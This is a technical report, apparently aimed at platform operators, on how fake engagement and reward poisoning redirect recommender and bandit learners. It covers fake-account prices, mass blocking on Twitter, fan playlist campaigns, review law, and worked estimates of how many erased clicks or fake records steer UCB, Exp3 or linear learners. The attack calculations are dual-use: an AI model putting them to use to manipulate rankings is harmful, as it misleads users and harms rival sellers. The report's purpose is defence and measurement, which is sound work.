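In March 2024, a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months for using bots to raise the play counts of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

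### What fake engagement costs

The best academic source on prices, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) in *Science*, covers accounts rather than clicks. Most platforms text a code to new users to confirm that their phone number works, and sellers offer to receive that code for customers. The paper introduced an index of what these sellers charge in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price over the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. The global average was $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

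Verifying the five accounts that can hide a restaurant in the fictional app would cost $1.30 at the US price. The sellers are not always reliable, though. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another.

For views and comments, the University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study by one of the same researchers. In August 2026, Tech Digest's *Fake social media engagement costs as little as $1.40* reported newer figures from Surfshark, a cybersecurity company with a commercial interest in public worry about online fraud. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake engagement on seven social networks in late 2025 for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts. It paid about €252 for more than 100,000 interactions, according to PPC Land's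 *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*.

| False signal | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 views | €0.11 | 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge |
| 1,000 views | $1.40 on TikTok, $6.70 on YouTube | Surfshark, a vendor |
| 1,000 comments | €50 | 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge |
| 1,000 comments | $93 on YouTube, $287 on Facebook | Surfshark, a vendor |
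| 1,000 interactions of mixed kinds | €2.50 | NATO centre's purchases |
| One five-star Amazon review of a $25 product that costs $15 to make | $19 | Formula of He and colleagues |

Price estimates for fake views differ by a factor of more than ten, so none is reliable enough to use in a budget. The ranking of signals by price is more dependable. Fake views cost almost nothing, comments cost many times more, and reviews that require a purchase cost far more still. An operator can use this ranking to judge which of its own signals are cheapest to fake. The number of false signals an attacker needs depends on the learning system.

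### Why removal counts don't measure what was missed

TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* ("A million banned bots a day, and no use"). He notes that not all were bots, since people run some fake accounts by hand.

The number of fake accounts TikTok caught doesn't show how well it detects them, because nobody outside the company knows how many there were. The published figure would be 86 million whether TikTok caught 96% of them and missed about 3.6 million, or caught half and missed another 86 million. A rise in the next quarter could mean better detection, more attacks or a broader definition of "fake".

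The number of accounts is also a poor measure of harm. Antipov describes a network of six profiles, run from Kazakhstan, that had almost 493,000 followers. Six accounts would be negligible in a total of 86 million. He argues that the useful figures are how many people a network reached and how long it ran before TikTok found it, and both are hard to learn from the company's reports. For a learning system, the delay matters as much as the number of accounts, because an account removed after a month could have influenced the ranking throughout that time.

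Deleting a fake account, even promptly, may leave its false signal behind. Surfshark's chief security officer told Tech Digest that when a platform deletes a fake account, the account's comments disappear but the views it generated remain in the count. Whether the learning system also retains those views depends on how the platform built it.

In the NATO centre's experiment, the researchers knew the total number of fakes because they had bought them, and they could check later which remained. More than 30,000 accounts had delivered the engagement. Four weeks later, most of the platforms had left the majority of the accounts and interactions in place, according to PPC Land. The Russian network VKontakte removed the highest share of accounts, 96%. These rates apply to engagement that anyone can buy openly, and platforms may well do worse against a more careful attacker.

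### Evidence that only a platform could supply

None of these cases includes platform logs showing that false rewards changed a live bandit algorithm's choices. Yang et al. saw recommendations change, but they observed the systems from outside, and those systems only counted co-visits. He et al. saw products rise in Amazon's search results but did not know which signals the ranking had used.

A platform could find out whether false events changed its own learner's choices. It would mark those events in its log, run one copy of the learner on the full log and another on the log without them, and compare the copies' choices. The comparison becomes less exact as the run continues, because when a copy picks an item that the live page did not show, the log contains no user response to it. But the operator can still see when the choices first differ and which item gained.

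An operator can test its learner privately, even if it has never been attacked. It can add false events to a copy of the log and count how many it takes to change the output of a copy of the learner. Few companies would want to publish the result, since it would reveal a weakness and how many false events an attacker would need to exploit it.

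## Deciding which coordinated behaviour counts as manipulation

At the end of March 2023, Twitter published part of the code that ranked its posts. Within days, a developer in Argentina pointed out that groups of users could push down an account they disliked. The complaint led to CVE-2023-29218, an entry in the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to NVD, the US government's version of that catalogue, attackers could lower a target's reputation score by having many accounts unfollow, mute, block and report it, and had done so in March and April 2023. Twitter replied that the effect of these actions on ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". MITRE has listed the entry as disputed since June 2023.

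Any operator that filters false interactions will run into this disagreement, so it needs a rule before it starts. It may see in its log that 500 accounts blocked one user within an hour, but it can't tell from the log whether those accounts belonged to a single person, a group acting on a shared grievance, or strangers who had all just read the same cruel post.

The critics have a good point about the purpose of a block, which already protects the person who makes it by hiding the account from her. Twitter also counted blocks against the account when ranking posts for everyone else, and the developer complained that this harmed reputations "without recourse", according to CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*.

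In Twitter's defence, blocks and mutes are among the clearest signs that people dislike what they see. A recommender that ignored them would go on showing abusive accounts to new readers. The obvious fixes also have drawbacks. One user suggested to Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, that Twitter should count only blocks from accounts with a blue tick. Twitter was then selling the tick for about $8 a month, so this would have let paying users decide whom everyone else saw, and an attacker could have bought ticks too.

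The weakness in the code is better established than any harm it did. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) cites the code itself, the developer's complaint, three tweets and a blog post to support its claim of real attacks. In February 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the entry that listed exploitation as "none". The design may still be in use. In *Does the new X Algorithm Discourage Debate in the Public Square?*, imkingginger, a commentator who examined newer published code with an AI tool, says the code still subtracts points for predicted mutes, blocks and reports.

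Sincere blocks can still mislead a learner. Suppose Twitter shows a post to 10,000 people and 20 of them block its author, a rate of 0.2%. Then 500 members of a hostile group follow a link to the account and block it. The rate now appears to be about 5%, but the next person who sees the post in her feed is no more likely to block the author than before. The 500 may all be real people who dislike him, but because they sought him out, their blocks are weak evidence of how the readers Twitter would choose will react. As a compromise, an operator could apply every block for the person who made it, but count it in other people's rankings only if the recommender had shown her the account. This would not stop a group whose members are shown the target's posts anyway.

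### When the users are genuine

When a platform's users coordinate to change what its system learns from them, researchers call it algorithmic collective action. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested a sympathetic version, in which fans of a little-known artist add one of her songs to their playlists. Playlists aren't strictly rewards, since the fans aren't responding to an item the platform showed them, but the recommender learns from them in a similar way. It estimates which songs tend to follow which, then suggests songs to continue a playlist.

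The test used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained it on a million Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017, after altering between 10 and 20,000 of them as a group of fans might. Each fan could make only one change, inserting the song once. They measured success as

amplification = share of other playlists that get the song as a suggestion / share of playlists the fans changed

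The song was new to the data, so without the fans nobody would have received it as a suggestion. An amplification of 1 means the song's share of suggestions matches its share of the playlists.

The result depended on where the fans put the song in their playlists. The best method for small groups was to place it right after the rarest song in each playlist. The recommender has few other examples of what follows a rare song, so one fan's playlist can determine what it recommends next.

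| Playlists changed | Suggested to, with chosen positions | Suggested to, with random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 0.46% of other playlists (amplification 23) | None |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1.6% (16) | 0.34% (3.4) |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 2.1% (11) | 0.86% (4.3) |

Amplification peaked at about 25, which was 40 times that of an average song equally common in the data, but the song still reached fewer than one playlist in a hundred. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular ones. With 2% of all playlists, they achieved an amplification of about 10, which put the song in the suggestions for one playlist in five.

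Other listeners lost little. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, the song displaced one the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of cases. The displaced songs came from artists at every level of popularity. The fans could also argue that the system was already lopsided, since 80% of the model's suggestions went to 10% of artists.

However, the recommender uses a song's position in a playlist as evidence of what people like to hear next, and the fans chose that position to influence the recommender. Their playlists are still partly sincere, because they do like the song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner concede that one person with many playlists could use the same method for private gain, and that popular artists could use it to become even more popular. Their simulation has only one group of fans, so it can't show what would happen if every artist's fans did this.

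Some papers on attacks call their own methods "collective action", including work on attackers who cannot observe the learner's choices, so the term doesn't settle whether a method is legitimate. A thousand fans and one person with a thousand accounts could create identical playlists, so an operator would have to look at who controls the accounts to tell them apart.

### Five tests and four cases

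**False identity** is the best thing to check first, because an operator can investigate it without judging anyone's motives. The operator looks for one person posing as several people or as somebody else. A pseudonym is harmless if one person is behind it. But this check doesn't catch the refunded Amazon reviewers, who were real customers using their own accounts.

A test based on **payment** would count those reviewers as manipulators, but it should cover only payment for a particular answer. Many shops offer a small reward for any review, good or bad, which may bring in more reviews without telling people what to write. Logs rarely record payments, so the operator will usually need other evidence, such as the seller's advertisement for reviewers.

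The test of **deception about experience** works for ratings, because someone who gives a restaurant one star implies that she has eaten there. A click or a block implies much less, so the test is little help with most of the signals a learner uses.

**Harm to others** isn't enough on its own to show that coordinated behaviour is manipulation, because anything that rises in a ranking pushes something else down. It is more useful for deciding how urgently to act, which depends partly on whether the harm falls on one person or is spread thinly over many.

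**The platform's terms** let users know in advance what the operator will not accept. But the operator writes them and could use them to ban any protest against itself, so the terms should follow from the other tests rather than replace them.

The four cases below are a restaurant that buys clicks from a click farm, the fans with their playlists, an online group whose members all block one person, and a protest in which workers who say a restaurant chain owes them wages ask supporters to rate it one star.

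| Test | Paid click farm | Fan campaign | Mass blocking | Workers' protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity? | Yes | No | Only if members use extra accounts | No |
| Payment for a particular answer? | Yes | No | Not usually | No |
| Deception about experience? | Yes, it imitates interested diners | No | No | Yes, by supporters who never ate there |
| Harm to others? | Spread over rival restaurants | Small and spread out, in simulation | Falls on one person | Falls on one business |
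| Breach of terms? | If they ban fake accounts | Only if they ban coordination | Only if they ban coordination | If they require a visit |
| Reasonable response | Discard the clicks and close the accounts | Keep the playlists, watch the scale | Apply each block for its maker, limit its effect on others | Discard ratings from people who never ate there, punish nobody |

The protest shows why discarding a signal and punishing a user should be separate decisions. The supporters may have an excellent cause, but their star ratings carry no information about the food, so a learner that recommends dinners should ignore those ratings. This doesn't mean the supporters deserve to lose their accounts. If the staff instead asked people to stop using the app for a week, which researchers call a data strike, there would be no false records to discard.

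Mass blocking is the hardest case, and reasonable operators will disagree about it. It can pass all three tests of honesty and still do more damage to its target than a click farm does to any one rival. But a ban on coordination would also apply to people who warn each other about a harasser. An operator that limits how blocks affect strangers' feeds doesn't have to decide which kind of group is behind them.

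### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, the main instrument is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on consumer reviews, which took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Businesses face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025).

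FTC staff interpret the rule narrowly in their guidance. Ordinary consumers aren't liable for the reviews they write, even if they accept money for giving five stars. The ban on false reviews covers claims about what happened to the reviewer, so someone who says she liked a meal she hated doesn't break it. The rule doesn't require websites that only host reviews to investigate them.

Click farms fall under a separate section on "fake indicators of social media influence". That section, *16 C.F.R. § 465.8* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), forbids selling or buying such indicators if the person knew or should have known they were fake, and if the indicators can materially misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. Followers, views, plays and likes from bots or hijacked accounts count. But the FTC declined to include numbers that the public can't see and that serve only to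 gain an algorithmic advantage, according to JD Supra's *What the FTC’s Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators of Social Media*. The section therefore doesn't cover hidden clicks and dwell time, the easiest ways to poison the restaurant app. Other laws may still apply, as fraud law did to Michael Smith's false plays.

Enforcement began slowly, with FTC warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). In April 2026, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a children's growth supplement, whose alleged tactics included rewards for five-star reviews and fake social media profiles. A court case against Premium Home Service followed in May, over five-star reviews of repair businesses that did not exist, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026).

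Two FTC lawsuits from October 2026 show that the legal basis for a case can depend on knowing who wrote the fake reviews. The FTC accused Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, of having staff and paid outsiders write reviews, and sued it under the rule. In its complaint against GovAssist, a passport service, the FTC called many reviews fabricated but did not identify who had written them, and it relied only on the older general ban on deception, according to Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026). A platform's records of who controlled which accounts could therefore matter in court. All four cases concern businesses that allegedly misled customers, and none depends on what a ranking algorithm learned.

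British law requires more of platforms. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, businesses must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake reviews off their sites. The Act also bans hiding negative reviews and presenting misleading star ratings. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of global turnover without going to court, as Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews* explains.

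The CMA opened five investigations into reviews in March 2026. One concerns whether the ratings system of the delivery company Just Eat inflated some restaurants' stars, so an operator can be investigated for how it calculates ratings as well as for its users' false reviews. All five were still open in mid-October, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). By then the CMA had settled seven cases under the Act, all about pricing and sales practices. It published guidance on fake reviews in April 2025, but it has not yet decided a case that would show how strictly it applies the duty to take reasonable steps.

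The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from posting or commissioning false reviews to promote products. Traders that display reviews must explain whether and how they check that the reviews come from real customers, and traders that claim they do must take reasonable steps to verify it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to consider deliberate manipulation of their service, including by fake or automated accounts, when they assess its risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million under that Act, partly because people could buy its blue tick without meaningful identity checks.

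Filtering can also break these laws. The CMA is investigating whether the car marketplace Autotrader left one-star reviews off its site and out of its star ratings. In the United States, a business may not imply that it shows all or most of its reviews if it has removed some for being negative, according to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025). An operator that filters out suspicious one-star ratings but keeps suspicious five-star ratings takes a legal risk and biases its learner. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a review for breaking its terms must normally tell the reviewer why.

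For the fictional restaurant app, a written rule might read:

- We count one response per person, and discard responses from hijacked accounts or from accounts that one operator runs in bulk.
- We discard any response that someone paid for on condition that it was favourable or unfavourable.
- We discard ratings from people who have not eaten at the restaurant, whether they gave one star or five.
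- We accept coordinated responses from genuine customers, but a member of staff reviews reports before they hide a restaurant.
- We close accounts only for false identity or for trading in responses, and we tell the owner why.

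## Estimating how much altered reward redirects a learner

An intruder who can edit the news page's click log needs to erase only about 420 clicks to make a UCB learner show headline B to nearly all of a million readers, even though headline A has the higher true click rate (0.10 against 0.08). The number is small because the alteration needed grows with the logarithm of the number of readers. That result holds only under certain conditions, and an operator has to check whether its platform meets them.

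### Why the total grows so slowly

Jun and colleagues start with an attacker who knows every item's true average reward. Whenever the page shows a rival of the target item, the attacker lowers the recorded reward, so that the rival appears to earn less than the target by at least a margin m. When the page shows the target, the attacker changes nothing. The cost follows in three steps:

1. In the altered records the target is the best option, and the learner can't distinguish these records from genuine ones with the same averages.
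2. A learner with logarithmic regret loses at most C log T over T rounds, for some constant C. Each showing of a rival counts as a loss of at least m, so the learner shows rivals at most (C/m) log T times.
3. The attacker pays only for those showings. If the average change to a rival's reward is at most D, the total alteration is at most D × (C/m) × log T.

An attacker can redirect an efficient learner by altering little reward, because the learner soon stops choosing options that look bad, which leaves hardly any rewards to alter. Altering rewards could not redirect a page that chose at random what to show each reader, because its choices would not depend on reward.

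Raising the target's reward requires a far larger total change. The attacker would have to add to the reward each time the page showed the target, which in a successful attack is almost every time, so the total change is proportional to T.

In practice the attacker doesn't know the true averages, but can estimate them from the genuine rewards while the learner runs. In the version for UCB, the attacker lowers each rival's reward just enough to keep the rival's average a margin m below a cautious estimate of the target's average. Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner then shows each rival at most 2 + 9σ² log T / m² times. In one of their simulations, with two options and ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse option 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it.

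For epsilon-greedy, the number of clicks the attacker must erase depends on how often the learner experiments. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the total again grows like log T. If ε stays at 0.1, the page keeps showing A to 5% of readers, and the attacker must erase more than a fifth of the resulting clicks for as long as the attack lasts, or a little over 1,000 clicks per million readers. This total is proportional to T but still small, so an operator shouldn't assume that linear growth means a large number of erased clicks.

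### The two headlines over a million readers

Suppose the page runs UCB with σ = 1/2 and the attacker erases every click on A from the start. A's recorded average is then 0, so only its bonus can bring it back to the page. If A has had N showings after T readers, the two scores are equal when

1.5√(log T / N) = 0.08 + 1.5√(log T / (T − N))

For a million readers log T is 13.8, and N comes to about 4,240. One in ten of those readers clicks, so the attacker erases about 424 clicks. (The limit of Jun and colleagues, with m = 0.08, gives about 4,860 showings. It is higher because it leaves out B's own small bonus.)

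The same method gives the amount of reward an attacker would have to alter at other levels of traffic. The last column shows how many false clicks an attacker would have to add to B to raise its average to 0.18, giving it the same 0.08 lead over A.

| Readers | Readers who see A | Clicks erased from A | Clicks to add to B instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 125 | 875 |
| 100,000 | 2,790 | 279 | 9,720 |
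| 1,000,000 | 4,240 | 424 | 99,600 |
| 10,000,000 | 5,410 | 541 | 999,000 |

Over a million readers, the page loses about 19,900 clicks compared with always showing A, whereas it would have lost 940 without the attack. The platform therefore loses about 45 real clicks for each click the attack erases.

Erasing only some of A's clicks takes more erasures in total than erasing all of them, because it leaves A looking better and the page keeps showing it.

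| Share of A's clicks erased | A's recorded rate | Readers who see A | Clicks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 4,240 | 424 |
| Half | 0.05 | 24,500 | 1,220 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 122,000 | 3,670 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 878,000 | 8,780 |

The attack in the last row fails because A still has the higher recorded rate. Jun and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting a fixed amount from every rival's reward works only if that amount exceeds the largest true gap between a rival and the target.

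The attack that alters the least reward erases all of A's clicks, which makes it easy to detect. A headline with a true click rate of 0.10 has about a 0.003% chance of getting no clicks in its first 100 showings, so anyone who looked at A's record would know that something was wrong. An attacker who erases only half the clicks avoids this problem but has to alter about three times as much reward.

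### Rewards that cannot fall below zero

Jun and colleagues let the attacker subtract any amount from a reward, and say that bounded rewards need a new analysis. Bounding the rewards makes a large difference. If the click log accepted any number, a single record of about −8 on A's second showing would lower A's average so much that A's bonus could not make up for it within a million readers.

When rewards are unbounded, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on how much an attacker must alter them to redirect UCB. The bound grows like √(log T) and comes to only about one click for the two headlines, so it gives an operator no real protection. Rejecting any value other than 0 or 1 helps much more, because the attacker then needs 424 plausible records instead of one absurd one. A platform lacks this check if its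 server accepts whatever value a browser reports.

The floor at zero also makes unpopular items harder to promote, because the attacker can't push a rival any lower than zero. If B's true click rate were 0.04, the attacker would have to erase about 1,490 clicks on A over a million readers. At 0.01 it would be about 12,200, and A would still reach 12% of readers. If nobody ever clicked on B, erasing all of A's clicks would only produce a tie. The attacker would then have to add clicks to B as well. (For an attacker limited to adding false records before launch, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, prove that the cost of redirecting UCB rises to about T^(2/3) when the target earns close to the minimum.)

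When the tampering starts matters just as much, and the log T result assumes that the attacker is there from the beginning. Suppose the tampering starts after a million readers, when A already has 95,300 clicks from 953,000 showings, and the attacker can change only new records. Over the next million readers, the attacker has to erase about 22,300 clicks, roughly fifty times as many as before, and A is still shown to 22% of those readers. A long genuine history is therefore good protection, provided nobody can edit it. This helps a news site less than a shop with a stable catalogue, because the site's stories are new every day.

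Each additional rival also increases the number of clicks the attacker must erase. If B had 50 rivals like A, the attacker would have to suppress each one separately, which would take about 21,000 erased clicks.

### When the attacker does not know the algorithm

An attacker may not know whether the platform runs UCB, Thompson sampling or its own algorithm. Liu and Shroff show that an attack can succeed without this knowledge. Their attacker keeps a running average of each item's unaltered rewards. When the platform shows an item other than the target, the attacker estimates how far that item's true average could exceed the target's, allowing for sampling error, and subtracts that amount from the reward. The attack works with high probability against any learner whose regret is logarithmic, and the total change to the rewards grows like log T.

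In simulations with two options and 100,000 rounds, the all-purpose attack altered much more reward against UCB than the attack Jun and colleagues designed for that algorithm. Against epsilon-greedy, it altered only slightly more than the specialised version. Keeping the algorithm secret therefore makes an attacker alter a little more reward, and an operator shouldn't count on more protection than that.

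Liu and Shroff also study the intruder who edits a stored batch of rewards before a nightly update. The intruder solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest edits that make the learner choose the target next. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 trials on each of three learners, with five options and 1,000 rounds of data. Liu and Shroff measured the edits as the square root of the sum of squared changes, divided by the same quantity for the genuine rewards. This ratio stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

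Those percentages are misleading for clicks. Suppose the day's log holds 1,000 showings of each headline, with 100 clicks for A and 80 for B. If the attacker could change all 2,000 records by 0.01 each, the headlines would tie and the ratio would be about 3%. But each record in a click log is either 0 or 1, so the attacker has to erase 21 of A's clicks to put B ahead, which gives a ratio of 34%. The number of altered records is the better measure here, and 21 of 2,000 is very few.

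### Learners built for the worst case

The learners described so far are designed for items with fixed average rewards. Adversarial bandit algorithms allow rewards to follow any pattern within a fixed range, even one chosen to maximize regret. The best known, Exp3, picks items at random with probabilities that it adjusts as it learns. Its regret, compared with always choosing the item that did best over the whole run, grows like √T.

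*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that such a learner is vulnerable to reward poisoning. Exp3's guarantee holds for the rewards it receives, so if an attacker has altered those to favour a target, low regret on them means choosing the target. The paper's attack, which is the one that erases every click on A, stays within the limits on rewards. Whenever the learner picks a rival, the attacker records the worst possible reward, and leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

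An attacker can redirect a learner with lower regret by altering less reward. Suppose that regret over T rounds grows like T^α, where α is at least 1/2 and less than 1, and that the target always earns at least a fixed amount ρ above the minimum. Each choice of a rival then counts as a loss of at least ρ, so the learner picks rivals at most about T^α/ρ times. The total change to the rewards is no larger than this number.

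If the target sometimes earns the minimum reward, the attacker also has to raise the target's rewards by a small amount that shrinks over time. The total change to rewards then grows like T^((1+α)/2), which is T^(3/4) for Exp3.

Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound. Any attack that works against every learner with regret of order T^α must, against at least one of them, change rewards by a total of at least order T^α. Their example is a version of Exp3 set to learn slowly. Their own attack matches this bound when the target's reward stays above the minimum. Otherwise, the best known attack makes a larger total change than the bound requires. An attacker who knows which learner the platform runs may need a smaller change, since the bound covers only attacks that work against all of these learners.

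The simulations lasted up to a million rounds. In one, the target earned half the maximum reward and its rival earned the maximum. Exp3 chose the target 1.5% of the time without the attack and 98.5% of the time with it, and the attack changed the rewards by a total of about 14,500. When the target earned nothing, Exp3 still chose it in 92.4% of rounds under attack, but the total change rose to about 114,000. A variant of Exp3 designed to tolerate corruption was harder to redirect, though it still chose the target in more than half the rounds.

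The same paper explains why an operator can't rely on total clicks to reveal an attack. Suppose two sellers offer equally popular products, and one manipulates the learner into always showing its own. The platform's click rate stays the same and its regret is zero, but the other seller's product is never shown.

### Catalogues that resist cheap redirection

In the examples so far, the learner has learned nothing about B from A's rewards. Many recommenders instead describe each item by a list of numbers, its features, and predict its reward as a weighted sum of them. If all items share the same weights, altering one item's rewards changes the predictions for the others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) found in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that this can make it impossible to redirect the learner with only a small total change to the rewards.

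Their example has three items with two features each: the target (0,1) and its rivals (1,2) and (−1,2). If the weights are a and b, the predicted rewards are

- target: b
- first rival: a + 2b
- second rival: −a + 2b

The rivals' rewards always add up to 4b, four times the target's reward. If the target earns 0.5, the rivals' rewards add up to 2, so at least one rival must earn 1 or more.

The attacker can't get around this by changing b. A successful attack makes the page show the target nearly all the time, so the learner collects many genuine rewards for it, which soon outweigh any small alteration. The attacker can still change a, but lowering it makes the first rival look worse and the second look better. For example, if the first feature measures an article's political slant and the second how local it is, a single weight on slant can represent a preference for one side or the other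 but not a dislike of both.

If the page drops the second rival, the protection disappears. The attacker can then alter rewards to fit a = −1 and b = 0.5, which leaves the target at 0.5 and lowers the remaining rival to 0.

The general condition takes the form of a search for false weights. They must satisfy three requirements:

- the target's predicted reward equals its true average;
- every rival's predicted reward is lower than the target's by at least a margin m;
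- the weights are no larger overall than the model allows for true ones.

An attacker who knows the true weights can find the largest possible m with standard software, because the search is a convex quadratic program. Wang and colleagues prove that if this maximum is positive, an attacker can redirect any learner with sublinear regret while the total amount of reward altered grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it is zero or negative, at least one ordinary learner, LinUCB (the linear version of UCB), resists every attack limited in this way.

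The condition is easier to picture as a weighted average of the rivals' features. In the example, averaging the two rivals' features gives (0,2), twice the target's. Any linear model must therefore predict that the rivals earn twice as much as the target on average, so it can't rank both rivals below the target. The same constraint protects the platform whenever some weighted average of the rivals has the target's features, or a larger multiple of them, and the target's reward is positive. An item whose features lie in the middle of the catalogue is therefore harder to promote than one with unusual features.

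Unrelated items have no such blends, so the attacker can lower each rival independently. Wang and colleagues recover the earlier results on ordinary bandits as a special case. They also note that the link between items disappears when the learner keeps separate weights for each item.

This protection applies to promoting a particular item, and it doesn't stop an attacker from burying one. In Wang and colleagues' example, the true weights are 1 and 1, so the items (0,1), (1,2) and (−1,2) earn 1, 3 and 1. An attacker can't promote (0,1) without altering a lot of reward. But false weights of −0.2 and 0.4 leave (−1,2) with its true reward of 1 and reduce (0,1) to 0.4 and (1,2) to 0.6. An attacker can therefore bury the best item, (1,2), by promoting (−1,2).

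An attacker who doesn't know the true weights has to learn something about them first. Wang and colleagues' method begins by altering all rewards so that the target looks best, which lets the attacker observe the target's true rewards. The attacker then tests the condition and, if it holds, switches to suppressing rivals. Against LinUCB, the total change to the rewards grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards behave differently after the switch, and a platform that checked for such changes might notice.

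The simulations don't show how often a catalogue is protected, or whether most real catalogues would pass the test. They used 30 items with 10 features, redrawn at random until the set was open to attack.

### When one choice affects the next

A bandit algorithm treats each visit as separate, but what a video site shows now may affect what the viewer wants next. A Markov decision process models this by placing the system in some state at each step and letting the learner's action affect both the reward and the next state. In the linear version, the rewards and the chances of moving to each state are linear functions of known features. The attacker's target is now a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

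*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to this setting. The attacker looks for false reward weights, one set for each step of an episode such as a viewing session. These weights must leave the true rewards of the target policy's actions unchanged. In every state that policy can reach, they must also make its action beat each alternative by a margin m in total expected reward from that step to the end of the episode. The attacker can impose the policy at sublinear cost if and only if the largest possible m is positive. For one-step episodes, this reduces to the condition of Wang and colleagues.

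The team tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, none of which is a recommender. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot learns to run. In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in Pendulum, the learner must balance a rod upright. These tasks aren't linear, so the team trained a neural network to produce a linear approximation of each. The approximations varied between training runs, and the same task could be judged vulnerable in one run and protected in another. The team collected 100 cases of each verdict and let the attacks run for up to 20,000 episodes.

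| Task | Attacker's target | Predicted vulnerable: attack succeeded | Predicted protected: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the rod out sideways | 97% | 93% |

The condition predicted the outcome well, but most of its errors were the dangerous kind, in which it classed a case as protected and the attack succeeded. This happened in between 7% and 12% of the cases it classed as protected. The failed attacks in the last column are also weaker evidence than the successful ones, because a better attack might have worked. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues similarly note that when their method for attackers who don't know the environment returns "not attackable", it means only that this method failed.

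The test evaluates a fitted model, and its verdict changed between training runs, so two equally good models of the same platform could get opposite verdicts.

### Applying the results to a platform

A platform that runs UCB can make a first estimate with one formula. Let q be the target's position in the range of possible rewards, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If the attacker records the lowest reward each time a rival appears, the number of records to control per rival is roughly

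2.25 × log T / q²

For clicks on B, q is 0.08. Star ratings are much more vulnerable because most restaurants score well above the minimum. A restaurant averaging 4.0 on a one-to-five scale has a q of 0.75, so over a million rounds the attacker needs to change only about 55 ratings per rival to one star. An operator could reasonably guard its stored ratings more closely than its clicks for this reason alone.

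Needing to erase more clicks won't deter someone with write access to the log, who can erase 4,000 as easily as 400. But the operator can use these numbers to see how small a trace the attack could leave. The 424 erased clicks are about 0.5% of the genuine clicks on the page in that time, too few to notice in a daily total. They are also all of A's clicks, so checks on individual items are much more likely to find them.

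If the learner is linear, the operator can also run the search for false weights on each item that someone might pay to promote, using its own estimates of the true weights. A positive margin is a good reason to treat the item as vulnerable. A negative margin is weaker evidence that the item is safe, because the operator's weights are estimates, the real rewards may not be linear, and the result can change when an item leaves the catalogue, as it did when the page dropped (−1,2). Even a correct negative result means only that the total reward an attacker must alter grows in proportion to traffic, which may not deter an intruder who needs to control the page for one afternoon.

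All of these attackers see which item the page showed before they alter its reward. This gives them more power than attackers who must commit to their changes before the learner chooses an item, so guarantees proved against the weaker attackers don't apply to them.

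## Estimating the damage when the attacker has only fake users

An attacker who can't edit the click log can still suppress headline A with fake visits. If A has had 100 genuine showings, about 4,400 fake showings without a click will stop a UCB learner from showing it again for a million rounds. An attacker who can edit the log gets much the same result by erasing about 424 clicks. Using only fake visits therefore takes about ten times as many false events, but they still make up less than half a percent of the traffic.

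This estimate uses the fake data injection model of Zeng and colleagues, in which the attacker can add valid records about any item but can't change genuine ones. In the stricter version, the attacker can add only a fixed number of records about an item at once, then has to wait before adding more. An attack succeeds if the learner chooses the target in nearly all genuine rounds while the false records' share of the total approaches zero.

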